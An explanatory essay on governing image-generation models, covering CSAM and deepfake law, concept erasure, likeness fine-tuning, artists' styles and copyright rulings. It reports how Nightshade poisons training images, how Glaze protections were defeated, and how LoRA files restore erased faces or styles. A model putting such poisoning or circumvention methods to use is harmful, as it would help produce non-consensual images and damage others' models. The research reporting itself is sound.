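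The British law is narrower but harsher. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A "thing" can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", which would include a file of weights. Safeguards do not excuse a model fine-tuned for this purpose, but the words "made or adapted for use" seem to exclude a general model that is merely able to make such images. People who possess or supply such a tool have a defence if they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. A website that hosts other people's files is protected if it did not know about the tool and removes it promptly after finding out. The government had not brought the section into force by July 2026.

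Another part of the same Act may pose a greater legal risk to developers of general systems. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes an offence of developing or offering an AI chatbot that generates certain prohibited content, and a new power for ministers to regulate illegal AI-generated material.

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Neither rule applies to the developer of the model that made the image, unless the developer also publishes it or runs the platform. Some states go further. Arkansas Act 827, cited by Kamachee and colleagues, lets the state's attorney general sue a developer if somebody used its image tool to make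 an unlawful deepfake and the developer had no reasonable safeguards.

### Testing for pictures that are illegal to make

Developers normally test a safeguard by trying to defeat it. For CSAM, a successful attempt is a crime in many countries, whatever the tester's motive. Hanson (2025), then the minister taking the British bill through the House of Lords, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* that developers therefore cannot tell when their safeguards fail or check whether a fix has worked.

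Whether a developer chooses removal or suppression, measuring $\varepsilon$, the highest chance that any prompt produces the concept, would mean asking for the concept many times and looking at the results. Measuring the recall of a data filter would mean keeping a labelled collection of the material it should catch. Developers can compare training pictures with lists of digital fingerprints of known CSAM without holding the originals, but this misses new material and doesn't show what the trained model can produce by combining things it has learned.

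The UK government proposed a power to let approved people test AI models for prohibited material without committing an offence, as its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes. Authorisation is necessary because a general exception for "testing" would give offenders an easy excuse. According to Hanson's letter, the defence would also cover extreme pornography and NCII. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that technology companies and child-safety charities could test a model before release under the proposal, although some campaigners wanted the government to do more.

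EU law is less settled. The new regulation calls for safeguards that "demonstrably" work, and its preamble allows that testers may legitimately produce CSAM to check compliance, but this depends on whether each country's law provides a defence. A developer in a country without one must still show that its safeguards work, but may not be able to test them lawfully.

A developer can avoid part of this problem by testing the component concepts separately. In most places, it is lawful to check whether a model can draw explicit pictures of fictional adults, and the developer can repeat the check after fine-tuning. If the model reliably fails, it probably cannot produce sexual images of children either, because it lacks one of the two concepts they combine. This evidence is indirect, but any developer can collect it without handling illegal images. For NCII tests, consenting adults can supply the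 photographs.

### Should adult nudity stay?

A model that cannot draw a naked body is no use for life drawing, much of the history of art, or a leaflet that shows women how to check their breasts for lumps. Adult performers may want to make images of themselves. Kamachee and colleagues accept that consensual uses exist, and note that some legal systems would probably protect consensual nudification as free expression. Filters also misjudge what counts as nudity. A developer who cleaned training data with the detector that counted bare feet and bellies as nudity would discard pictures of swimmers and babies.

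However, making consensual sexual images takes almost the same ability as making non-consensual intimate images (NCII) or child sexual abuse material. A developer who releases a model openly cannot limit that ability to people with good intentions. Most legitimate users also lose little if a general model cannot make nudes, because they can use photographs, drawings and specialised tools. Victims of NCII have no similar way to avoid harm, and they had no say in the developer's decision.

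For an open model that makes realistic pictures or video, the second argument seems stronger. Filtering out explicit photographs and videos removes an ingredient of both kinds of abuse, and a developer can lawfully test whether that ingredient is gone. It is less clear whether paintings, sculptures and medical drawings could stay in the training data. Keeping them would preserve some of the legitimate uses and perhaps help the model draw bodies correctly. But the model might combine anatomy learned from paintings with skin learned from photographs of clothed people to make a realistic nude. No published experiment has measured how often this happens, and a developer could run one with fictional adults before deciding.

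A closed service has less reason to remove its model's ability to generate nudity, because it can offer nudity to adults who have verified their age, refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph, and withdraw a feature as soon as people abuse it. These controls only work if the company is willing to refuse paying users. A developer of a medical or art-education tool can also train a separate model on suitable images and limit who has access to it.

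Artists who depend on open models would lose the most from filtering. They could restore a model's ability to generate nudity by fine-tuning it on lawful images, but they would then have to decide, as the original developer did, whether to publish the result.

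## Should a model be able to depict real people?

A model that cannot draw a naked body can still put a real person's face into a fake advertisement. It can also draw a prime minister as a toddler for a satirical magazine, illustrate a history lesson, or create a fake speech to show voters. All of these uses require only a recognisable likeness. Whether the result is harmful depends on what viewers will believe and whether the person agreed, and a program can't determine either from the face.

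### How a model comes to know a face

An image model connects a name with a face by training on many captioned pictures of the same person. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many it needs. They define the imitation threshold for a person as

$$\min\{\,k : \text{a model trained on } k \text{ pictures of the person draws them recognisably}\,\}$$

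"How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?" estimates how many training pictures of a person a model needs before it can imitate their likeness. It compares people who appeared more or less often in the training data of Stable Diffusion, because training several models on different numbers of pictures of one person could cost an estimated $10 million. The study generated 1,000 pictures of each of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, and used a face-recognition program to compare them with the training pictures. For people with few training pictures, the similarity was close to zero. In versions 1.1 and 1.5 it jumped at about 364 training pictures for celebrities and 234 for politicians, and in version 2.1 at about 527 and 369. Human ratings of 40 celebrities' pictures agreed with the celebrity threshold 82.5% of the time.

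The earlier versions were trained on 2.3 billion captioned pictures, so 364 pictures is about one in six million. Few private people have hundreds of captioned photographs on the public web, so typing a neighbour's name normally produces a picture of someone else.

The threshold is only a rough guide. The model drew the actress Thandiwe Newton fairly well even though she seemed to have only 172 pictures, because another 12,177 had captions that spelled her name "Thandie". Cacee Cobb had 706 pictures but appeared alone in only six, and the model did not learn her face. Newer models may also need fewer examples.

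A developer could use this by replacing most people's names in the captions with "a man" or "a woman". The model would still learn what people look like, but would connect few faces with names. Such a filter could easily miss someone, as the two spellings of Newton's name show. A user could also still supply the face.

### Bringing a face in from outside

Some portrait generators take the face from an uploaded photograph, as Grok's image-editing feature does. An encoder turns the photograph into a list of numbers, and the model combines these with a prompt to draw the same person in a different setting. Removing celebrities' names from a model would not prevent a fraud like the one in early 2024, when fraudsters used a video call with fake versions of an employee's colleagues to persuade the employee, who worked for the engineering firm Arup, to transfer about $25 million.

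People can also personalise a downloaded model by fine-tuning it on photographs of one person. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights $W$ alone and trains a small addition to them:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. $B$ could have 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ could have 8 rows and 1,000 columns, so together they hold only 16,000. They fit in a small file that other people can download and add to their own copy of the model.

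*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted model variants on two model-sharing sites. On Civitai, uploaders had tagged 34,439 of them "Celebrity", and these had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. About 80% used LoRA. Some needed as few as 20 photographs, and one tutorial advertised that training took 15 minutes on a consumer computer. Fine-tuning can work with 20 photographs where pretraining needs hundreds, probably because the model has already learned what faces look like and fine-tuning repeats the same few pictures many times.

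The researchers also labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand. Around 2,080 of them imitated an identifiable person. These made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the variants of Flux, which is newer. Almost all of them (96%) targeted women. Many appeared to be for intimate images, but the same files can put the person's face into any scene.

People used the label "celebrity" loosely. More than 1,000 of the models tagged "celebrity" also had an Instagram tag, and one of these depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Others depicted film stars such as Scarlett Johansson, whom older versions of Stable Diffusion could probably already draw. People presumably made personalised models of her to get a better likeness.

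Hugging Face already prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented, but the researchers found almost 200 such models there. Civitai's rules at the time mainly restricted the example pictures on its pages, so an uploader could advertise a model with innocent pictures and leave users to make pictures that the rules kept off the page. The counts end in December 2024, before Civitai banned models of real people, and they leave out anything shared privately. One user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models, which suggests that hosts could greatly reduce the number of such models by banning a few accounts. But half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model, and they would be harder to stop.

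### Erasing a person from the model

Erasure can still stop casual requests by name. As with other concepts, the model usually learns to draw a replacement, in this case an anonymous person. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method in which the model first draws 64 pictures from prompts such as "Candid photo of Brad Pitt laughing outdoors". A program then edits each picture to fit the same prompt with "a man" in place of the name, and the pairs of original and edited pictures are used to train the model to make that substitution.

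Testers usually check whether a celebrity has been erased by running the pictures through a program that recognises celebrities, so a picture with no face counts as a success. *TEA* (2026) therefore checks that a face is still there. After one, five or ten celebrities were erased, its method still produced a face in at least 96.8% of pictures, and Unified Concept Editing did so in more than 98%.

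Erasing one person also changes other people's faces, because all faces share so much structure. The table gives more of Upman and colleagues' results for AdaVD and their own method, CARE. The figures are FID scores (lower is better) for people the erasure was not meant to affect.

| Person kept | Bruce Lee erased, AdaVD | Bruce Lee erased, CARE | Marilyn Monroe erased, AdaVD | Marilyn Monroe erased, CARE |
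|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Cruise | 13.11 | 5.89 | 9.33 | 4.53 |
| Anne Hathaway | 6.39 | 5.07 | 5.43 | 5.01 |
| Melania Trump | 5.08 | 4.37 | 4.46 | 4.36 |

AdaVD changed pictures of Tom Cruise the most, as measured by FID, whichever star it erased. He looks no more like Marilyn Monroe than Anne Hathaway does, so resemblance alone doesn't explain whose pictures change most. FID doesn't show whether viewers could still recognise him. A program that recognises only celebrities can't measure the effect on an unknown person who looks like one or shares a name with one. Erasing Chris Evans the American actor would probably also affect Chris Evans the British broadcaster.

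Erasing one person is even harder when the picture includes others. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tested prompts that named one person to erase, such as Elon Musk or Bill Clinton, and another to keep. Most earlier methods either changed the whole picture or left the target recognisable. The paper's method did better by changing only part of the picture.

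Researchers have not agreed on how many people a developer can erase before a model's quality falls. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) erased ten celebrities at once and found that they stayed recognisable under three earlier methods, but not after training on more varied prompts. *UnHype* (2026) tests erasing 100 public figures while keeping 100 others. Unified Concept Editing badly damaged a model when it was used to remove 500 artists, and a developer's list would soon be far longer than that if a sizeable fraction of the public asked to be erased.

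Preventing users from generating a person's likeness from a photograph requires a different method. *IREU* (2026) alters a portrait generator's encoder so that it converts photographs of a chosen person into the encoding of an invented one. Anyone who uploads that person's photograph should then get a stranger's face, while other people's portraits stay accurate. This approach suits a closed service, although the developer first needs photographs of everyone it wants to protect. Someone who runs an open model can avoid the protection by using a different encoder.

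### What developers have allowed

At first, OpenAI blocked celebrity names in DALL-E 2 and tried to prevent the model from making realistic pictures of real people's faces. In September 2022, the company began letting users upload and edit photographs of faces if they had the person's consent.

In March 2025, OpenAI allowed its 4o image generator to depict adult public figures unless they opted out, while trying to block realistic pictures of famous children. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, explained that it did not want to decide who was important enough to deserve protection. But an opt-out leaves the work to the people depicted, who have to know that the service exists.

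OpenAI launched its Sora 2 video app in September 2025 and required people's consent before the app's main likeness feature could depict them. Users recorded a short video of themselves, which the service used to check who they were and copy their face and voice. They then chose who could use their likeness, and could later withdraw permission or remove videos that showed them.

The controls had gaps. Users could make videos of historical figures, and in October 2025 OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful ones. Users also made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, and OpenAI then tightened its safeguards.

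Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a note now at the top of OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI closed Sora because it used too much computing power, so the closure is not evidence that the consent feature failed. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company hoped to bring the model back, but it is unclear whether the consent feature would return with it.

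Google's rules show how little a limit on names may achieve. After Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of people in early 2024, the company stopped it from drawing people at all. When the feature returned that August, Google said it would not support realistic pictures of identifiable individuals. A year later, Google promoted a new image model partly for how well it preserved a person's face when users edited a photograph. The company added visible and invisible watermarks to the results.

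### What the law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, with exceptions that include freedom of expression. Regulators have disagreed about whether this right applies to a model's weights. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, so people's rights apply to its inputs and outputs instead. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, decided that it depends on the model. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining that data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

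An image model that draws a recognisable politician from her name would seem to fail that test, but the developer wouldn't necessarily have to erase her from the weights. France's data-protection regulator, the CNIL, prefers retraining but accepts effective output filters where retraining would be disproportionate. European data-protection law can therefore lead to either removal or suppression. A politician's request also has to be weighed against the public's interest in depicting her.

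Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October 2026 to stop people from sharing realistic imitations of someone's appearance or voice without consent. She hopes it will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). An earlier draft would have taken effect in July. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, explains that the draft was meant to give people a legal basis for demanding the removal of such imitations under the EU's existing rules for online platforms.

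The bill would still allow satire, parody, and political or social criticism, unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, as Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports. A question to the minister in Folketinget, the Danish parliament, cited a warning about the earlier draft from the think tank Justitia that people might not know which satire was safe to publish, because Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation".

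In the United States, the NO FAKES bill would create a federal right to control one's voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*), but it still needed to pass both chambers of Congress. Platforms would have to remove unlicensed replicas of people (Roll Call, 2026, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*). Trendacosta (2026) opposes the bill for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, arguing in *Tell Congress* that it would add another layer of internet censorship without targeting the real privacy harms.

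State laws vary. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers tools as well as publications, but only if a tool's main purpose is to produce someone's likeness or voice without permission. It probably doesn't cover a general image model, but it might cover a model trained to imitate one singer. In 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election material for violating freedom of speech. The maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris had challenged the law.

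None of these laws requires a general model to be unable to draw real people.

### Satire and consent

Removing public figures from a model protects the people who least need protection, since a president, for example, has more ways to answer a mocking picture than most people do. It also makes them harder to satirise, because satire depends on the audience recognising its target. An opt-out list has the same weakness if a head of state can use it on the same terms as anyone else. Removal also rules out every future picture in advance, whereas a court can judge a particular picture in context.

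The argument from consent starts with how a realistic fake affects the person it depicts. Somebody turned Stampe's profile photograph into a video in which she appeared to speak. She told B.T. that the video might have carried a satire label, but she still found it deeply intrusive, and some viewers could have believed it. She also mentioned Karsten Hønge, another Danish politician, whose likeness people had used in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland. A politician's power does not make voters less likely to believe a fake.

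These arguments conflict less if a service treats a caricature differently from a realistic video. Almost nobody mistakes a cartoon of a minister for a recording of her, and the cartoon satirises her just as well. Removing her face from the model prevents both, whereas a filter outside the model can block or label the realistic video and still allow the cartoon. The filter will sometimes misjudge a picture, and some good satire needs to look real, but the developer can correct those mistakes one at a time.

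The argument from satire is much weaker for private people, because there is seldom a public reason to show a neighbour saying something she never said. Most models cannot depict her from her name alone, so the danger comes from users supplying her photograph.

### Where consent checks work better

Consent checks suit services that copy a particular person's face or voice. An advertiser can show a licence from the actor, and a user who wants to appear in a video can record a live check, as Sora's users did. An editing service could require the same kind of proof before it turns a portrait into a realistic video. It does not need consent checks for ordinary edits to holiday photos, where getting agreement from everyone in the background would be impractical.

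News and history need a different approach, because a journalist should not need a politician's permission to illustrate a story about him, and dead people cannot give permission. Provenance marks are more useful here. They are labels, signed records attached to a file, or watermarks in the picture that identify it as generated. Hawkins and colleagues note that the EU AI Act already requires developers to use such marks. The marks help an honest publisher tell its audience that a picture is generated, but they do little against fraud. Tools for removing Sora's visible watermark appeared online soon after the app launched, and a criminal can use a model that adds no mark. A bank that receives a payment request by video should confirm it through another channel, whether or not the video carries a mark.

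A developer that releases a model's weights openly can't enforce consent or marking. It can still avoid teaching the model the names of thousands of little-known people, which would hinder satirists and historians very little. After that, the most effective controls are on the sites that host personalised models and the platforms where people share the results.

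## Should artists' styles and copyrighted characters be removed?

Taking names out of captions would also stop a model from connecting an illustrator's name with her style. Whether to do that is a separate question from whether to remove Mickey Mouse or how to stop a model from reproducing a particular photograph, because copyright treats styles, characters and individual works differently, and models learn them in different ways.

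### A style, a character and a work

Copyright protects the form an author gives to an idea, not the idea itself. A style is a set of habits, such as using thick, swirling brushstrokes or painting orange skies, and anyone may adopt it. If copyright covered styles, the first Impressionist could have stopped others from painting that way. A new picture in an illustrator's style therefore doesn't normally infringe her copyright unless it also copies recognisable parts of one of her pictures.

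A character can have its own copyright. In 2015, a US appeals court held that copyright protects the Batmobile, Batman's car, because it keeps distinctive traits from one story to the next. So a picture of Darth Vader can infringe even if no film shows him in that pose. Copyright in different versions of a character can also expire at different times. US copyright in the 1928 Mickey Mouse expired at the start of 2024, but later versions are still protected. A developer who removes every Mickey therefore also removes one that Americans may freely draw.

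Memorised works are the easiest of the three to deal with. A model can reproduce a text or a picture almost exactly, usually because the training data held many copies of it. Earlier research that Verma and colleagues cite found that duplicates make this more likely. Deleting the extra copies before training does the model little harm. This doesn't work for a style, because a model learns it from many different pictures.

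### How many paintings teach a style?

The imitation threshold that Verma and colleagues estimated for faces also exists for styles. They searched the captions of Stable Diffusion's training data for the names of 400 classical and 400 modern art styles. Across faces and styles, only about 60% of the pictures whose captions included a name actually showed that person or style, so they used a program to compare each picture with up to ten reference pictures and discard it if it didn't match.

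As with faces, they then compared generated pictures with the training pictures. They used a standard statistical method to find the number of training pictures at which average similarity first jumped.

| Model | Classical styles | Modern styles |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 112 pictures | 198 pictures |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 185 pictures | 241 pictures |

An art expert who rated pictures in 20 styles agreed with the threshold on 95% of them, but that is one person's opinion. The estimate also assumes that the model learns equally from every picture, and the model might need fewer pictures to imitate an artist with a simple, consistent style. Verma and colleagues suggest that the threshold could be evidence in copyright claims, but it can't support a claim about style on its own, because imitating a style is not an infringement.

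The threshold is more useful for planning a filter, since it means that the filter can miss some pictures, though not many if the artist is popular. For an artist with 5,000 training pictures, a filter would have to find about 97.8% to leave fewer than 112. The best detector of children in Creţu and colleagues' experiment found 93.9% of its targets, and a filter with that rate would leave about 305 pictures. For Van Gogh, who has about 213,000, the filter would have to find 99.95%.

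Artists' alternative names cause trouble too, as Thandiwe Newton's did. Only 19 pictures matched the full name of the French painter Gustav Adolf Mossa, but 15,850 matched "Mossa".

### A model that had seen almost no art

All of this concerns what a model learns in pretraining. *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if a developer leaves out nearly all art and someone adds a few paintings later.

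They started with about 11 million photographs, some of which showed art, such as a tapestry on a wall or a logo on a van. They removed pictures whose captions contained words for art, then used CLIP to score how closely each remaining picture matched such words and removed those with high scores. In hand-checked samples of 10,000 pictures, the number containing art fell from 315 to about 70, mostly sculptures, logos or installations. The final set had 9.11 million pictures, so at that rate roughly 65,000 still showed some art.

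Ren and colleagues trained the image-making parts of the model from scratch on these photographs. The usual text encoder had been trained on captioned pictures and might have contained information about what a Monet looks like, so they used one trained only on text.

To add a style, they collected between 9 and 50 paintings by one artist (22 on average) and trained a small LoRA addition, $\theta'$, to make this sum small:

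$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta+\theta'}(z_t, t, C^*) - \epsilon \rVert^2 + w\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta+\theta'}(z_t, t, C) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, t, C) \rVert^2$$

$C$ is a plain caption of a painting, such as "people walking along a riverside path", and $C^*$ is the same caption followed by "in the style of" and a made-up word. The first term trains the model to produce the painting when the made-up word is present. The second keeps the model's prediction for the plain caption close to what it was before training, so that the style appears only when the prompt includes that word. The weight on the second term, $w$, is set to 50.

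Forty-two people looked at three real paintings by an artist and chose which of two generated pictures matched the style better. In 76.2% of comparisons, they preferred the art-free model with its addition to Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. This comparison favored the art-free model because only it had received extra training. When Stable Diffusion received a similar addition, the two did about equally well, even though nearly a third of Stable Diffusion's training pictures contained art.

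Leaving art out of the training data did make it harder to copy a style without fine-tuning. StyleAligned, which transfers a style without further training, scored 0.47 for style similarity on Stable Diffusion and only 0.22 on the art-free model. But fine-tuning on a couple of dozen paintings takes few resources, so restricting the training data may not be enough to protect a style, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge.

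They also traced which training pictures had contributed most to the imitations. For a Picasso imitation, the top five were all Picasso paintings. For imitations of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top pictures were ordinary photographs. Part of what viewers recognise as a Matisse evidently depends on colours and shapes that a model can learn from such photographs.

### Characters that appear without being named

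A model can produce a copyrighted character for a user who never asked for one. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested image and video models with 50 popular characters and found that describing a character often worked as well as naming it. The words "videogame" and "plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. A video-game plumber in the training captions is nearly always Mario, so the model learns little about any other.

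OpenAI's DALL-E service rewrites users' prompts before generating an image, partly to replace protected names with general descriptions. Luxi He and colleagues found that rewriting alone was insufficient, which makes sense if the description still leads the model to the same character. Adding a negative prompt, which steers the model away from named things during generation, worked better. They also checked whether the image still matched the user's request, because someone who asks for a plumber should still get a plumber.

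Newer commercial services seem to have the same problem. In its 2025 complaint against the image service Midjourney, Warner Bros. alleged that a request for a "classic comic book superhero battle" produced Superman and Batman. Warner Bros. selected this example, which doesn't show how often such requests produce copyrighted characters. A user who doesn't recognise a less famous character may unknowingly publish an infringing image.

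### Glaze and Nightshade

Some artists have tried to make their pictures useless for training. Glaze, which researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2023, changes a painting's pixels slightly before the artist puts it online. If $x$ is the painting and $x_T$ is a version of it in a very different style, Glaze looks for a change $\delta$ that makes

$$\lVert \Phi(x + \delta) - \Phi(x_T) \rVert^2$$

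as small as possible, while keeping the visible difference below a fixed limit. $\Phi$ is an encoder like those inside image models. To a person, the result still looks like the artist's charcoal portrait, but the encoder gives it numbers typical of, say, an abstract painting. A model fine-tuned on such pictures should learn the wrong style.

Nightshade, from the same group, is meant to damage models whose developers collect pictures without permission. It alters a picture of a dog so that the encoder's numbers for it resemble those for a picture of a cat. If enough altered pictures enter the training data, prompts for dogs start to produce cats. In the designers' tests, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt a single prompt in SDXL.

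Neither Glaze nor Nightshade has lasted well as a defence. Honig, Rando and their colleagues found in 2024 that existing protections against style imitation, including Glaze, failed even against people with little technical skill. Their most successful attacks didn't require access to a model's weights, so the weakness also affects closed services that offer fine-tuning. In 2025, another university team presented LightShed, a program that recognised pictures altered by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and could remove much of the alteration.

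An artist has to choose a protection when she publishes, but a copier can keep the file and wait for a better way around the protection. She also can't recall unaltered copies already in circulation. Ren and colleagues needed only about 22 paintings per artist, so a mid-career illustrator has almost certainly published enough already. Glaze may still deter a casual copier, and Nightshade may make collecting pictures carelessly more expensive, but an artist shouldn't rely on either to keep her style out of a model.

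### Do the weights contain a copy?

Artists and companies have had more success in court, though judges disagree about what a trained model is. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court of Justice considered a claim that Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion on millions of Getty's photographs without permission. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It had also dropped its claim about infringing outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them.

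Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy", namely the model. The judge accepted that an electronic file can be such a copy, but only if it has at some time contained the work. She found that the weights never had, and called them "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". Getty had not argued that the model stored its photographs, so the court did not have to examine how much a model can memorise.

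A week later, a court in Munich took the opposite view of a language model. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT's models reproduced song lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the model and that it didn't matter how memorisation works in detail (Taylor Wessing, 2025). European law allows some copying for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections). *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court accepted this exception for preparing the training data but not for the training itself. The court also declined to hold users responsible for the outputs because OpenAI controlled the data and the design of the model, according to the law firm deBandt.

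The same court ruled against Suno, a music generator, on 31 July 2026, in a case about songs including "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young" (n-tv, *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen*, 2026). The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards some of the original and still counts as a copy, according to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) in The Freelance, a journalists' union newsletter.

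Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court in the OpenAI case stretched the meaning of "reproduction" and undermined the exception for data mining by treating an accidental side effect of training as copying. He has a point about purpose, since no developer wants a chatbot to memorise pop songs. But if people can extract the lyrics, an accidental copy harms the songwriter as much as a deliberate one.

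Both disputes are continuing. The High Court of Justice gave Getty permission to appeal *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) that December because no court had considered the question before. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. The OpenAI case is pending before Munich's higher regional court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

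American courts have focused on "fair use", a defence that depends partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original. Taylor Wessing explains that the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case about books, considered memorisation only as a risk that the model would output the books. The judge found little proof that it did.

The main American case about characters has not got that far. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed that September. They object that the service draws characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader, while Midjourney says that training on them is fair use (Сизов (2026), *Midjourney*). In July 2026, Midjourney asked the court to make the studios disclose more about their own use of AI (Moon (2026), *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court*). It has also cited a Supreme Court decision from March,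 which limits internet providers' liability for their customers' infringements, to try to narrow the case. The studios reply that the decision doesn't protect a company that deliberately promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

Midjourney and the studios are still exchanging evidence. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that on 29 September a judge approved an arrangement requiring Midjourney to copy all the training pictures and videos for versions 4 to 8 of its model into storage that the studios' lawyers control.

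### What each ruling asks of a developer

If copyright liability depends only on a model's outputs, a developer whose model has memorised a song does enough by filtering out the lyrics every time. In Getty's abandoned claim, for example, the judgment records that blocking the prompts had substantially given Getty what it wanted. An adviser to the EU's highest court has taken a similar approach, suggesting that Google could be liable for Gemini answers that infringe copyright (Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*), and a good filter would block those answers too.

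If the weights contain a copy, the filter doesn't remove it. The Munich court ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany, so a developer must either make the model unable to reproduce them or keep the model on servers abroad. Developers who publish the weights can't rely on foreign servers, because anyone in Germany who downloads the model makes another copy. The London judge made a similar distinction in case the appeal succeeds. If the model were an infringing copy, people in Britain who downloaded it would be importing it, while those who used Stability's hosted service on foreign servers would not. A ruling that weights can be copies therefore affects open models most.

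The court in the Suno case found four separate infringements. The table shows how far each remedy could plausibly cure them for a developer without a licence.

| Infringement | Output filter | Unlearning | Leaving the songs out from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying songs in order to train | No | No | Yes |
| Memorising them in the model | No | Only if nobody can recover them | Yes |
| Offering the model to the public | Probably not | Only if nobody can recover them | Yes |
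| Producing them as outputs | Yes, if it catches them all | Yes, if it works on every prompt | Mostly |

The first row is the main reason unlearning may not cure an infringement. Unlearning changes the model from now on, but the developer has already made the training copies and may still owe damages for them. The second row depends on how thoroughly the method removes the concept. Many methods leave it recoverable, and a recoverable song is probably still a copy under the Munich court's reasoning. The last row includes "mostly" because of cases like the one Bogen and colleagues describe, in which CommonCanvas drew Mickey Mouse without being trained on Disney's own pictures.

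None of these rulings gives a developer a reason to remove a style. A model that can imitate a living illustrator's style but can't reproduce any of her pictures contains no copy of her work, even by the Munich court's standard.

### Who loses if a style goes, and who loses if it stays?

A model without Van Gogh's style can't show a student how he might have painted her street, and one without Munch's can't help a cartoonist put a politician into *The Scream*. Styles also belong to more than one person. Erasing Degas changed pictures in the style of Mary Cassatt, and the art-free model's imitations of Matisse came largely from photographs. When an artist died long ago, there is nobody to compensate and almost no case for removal.

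The harm to a living artist is that customers may no longer need to hire her. The name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy illustrator, became one of the most popular in Stable Diffusion prompts. In 2022, *MIT Technology Review* reported that people had used it about 93,000 times on one site, compared with around 2,000 for Picasso's. Human imitators have always needed years of practice, and each could paint only so many pictures. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that imitating a style can damage an artist's market even when no single picture infringes, and thinks this could count against a developer who claims fair use. American law could therefore protect styles indirectly, by making it more expensive to train on artists' work without a licence.

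Removing Rutkowski's style would give him only limited protection. Prompts with his name worked poorly in version 2 of Stable Diffusion, but by 2023 users had trained and shared online a small LoRA addition that restored his style. Users would probably do the same for any artist popular enough for removal to matter.

Owners of copyrighted characters have much stronger legal rights than artists have over their styles, and a picture of Darth Vader on a T-shirt competes directly with Disney's own merchandise. But parody needs the actual character, just as political satire needs a recognisable politician. Removing the character prevents both uses, while a filter can try to allow the parody and block the T-shirt. A company worried about lawsuits will probably still block parodies by mistake more often than it lets merchandise through.

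### Opt-outs, licences and blocked names

An opt-out lets artists ask developers to leave their work out of future training. It respects the artist's choice and leaves the rest of the training data intact, but it covers only the copies that the artist or developer can find. An illustrator who withdraws the 300 pictures on her own website may have 2,000 more on fan pages and shopping sites, far more than a model needs to imitate her style. Famous artists benefit least because they have the most copies in circulation. An opt-out also doesn't change existing models.

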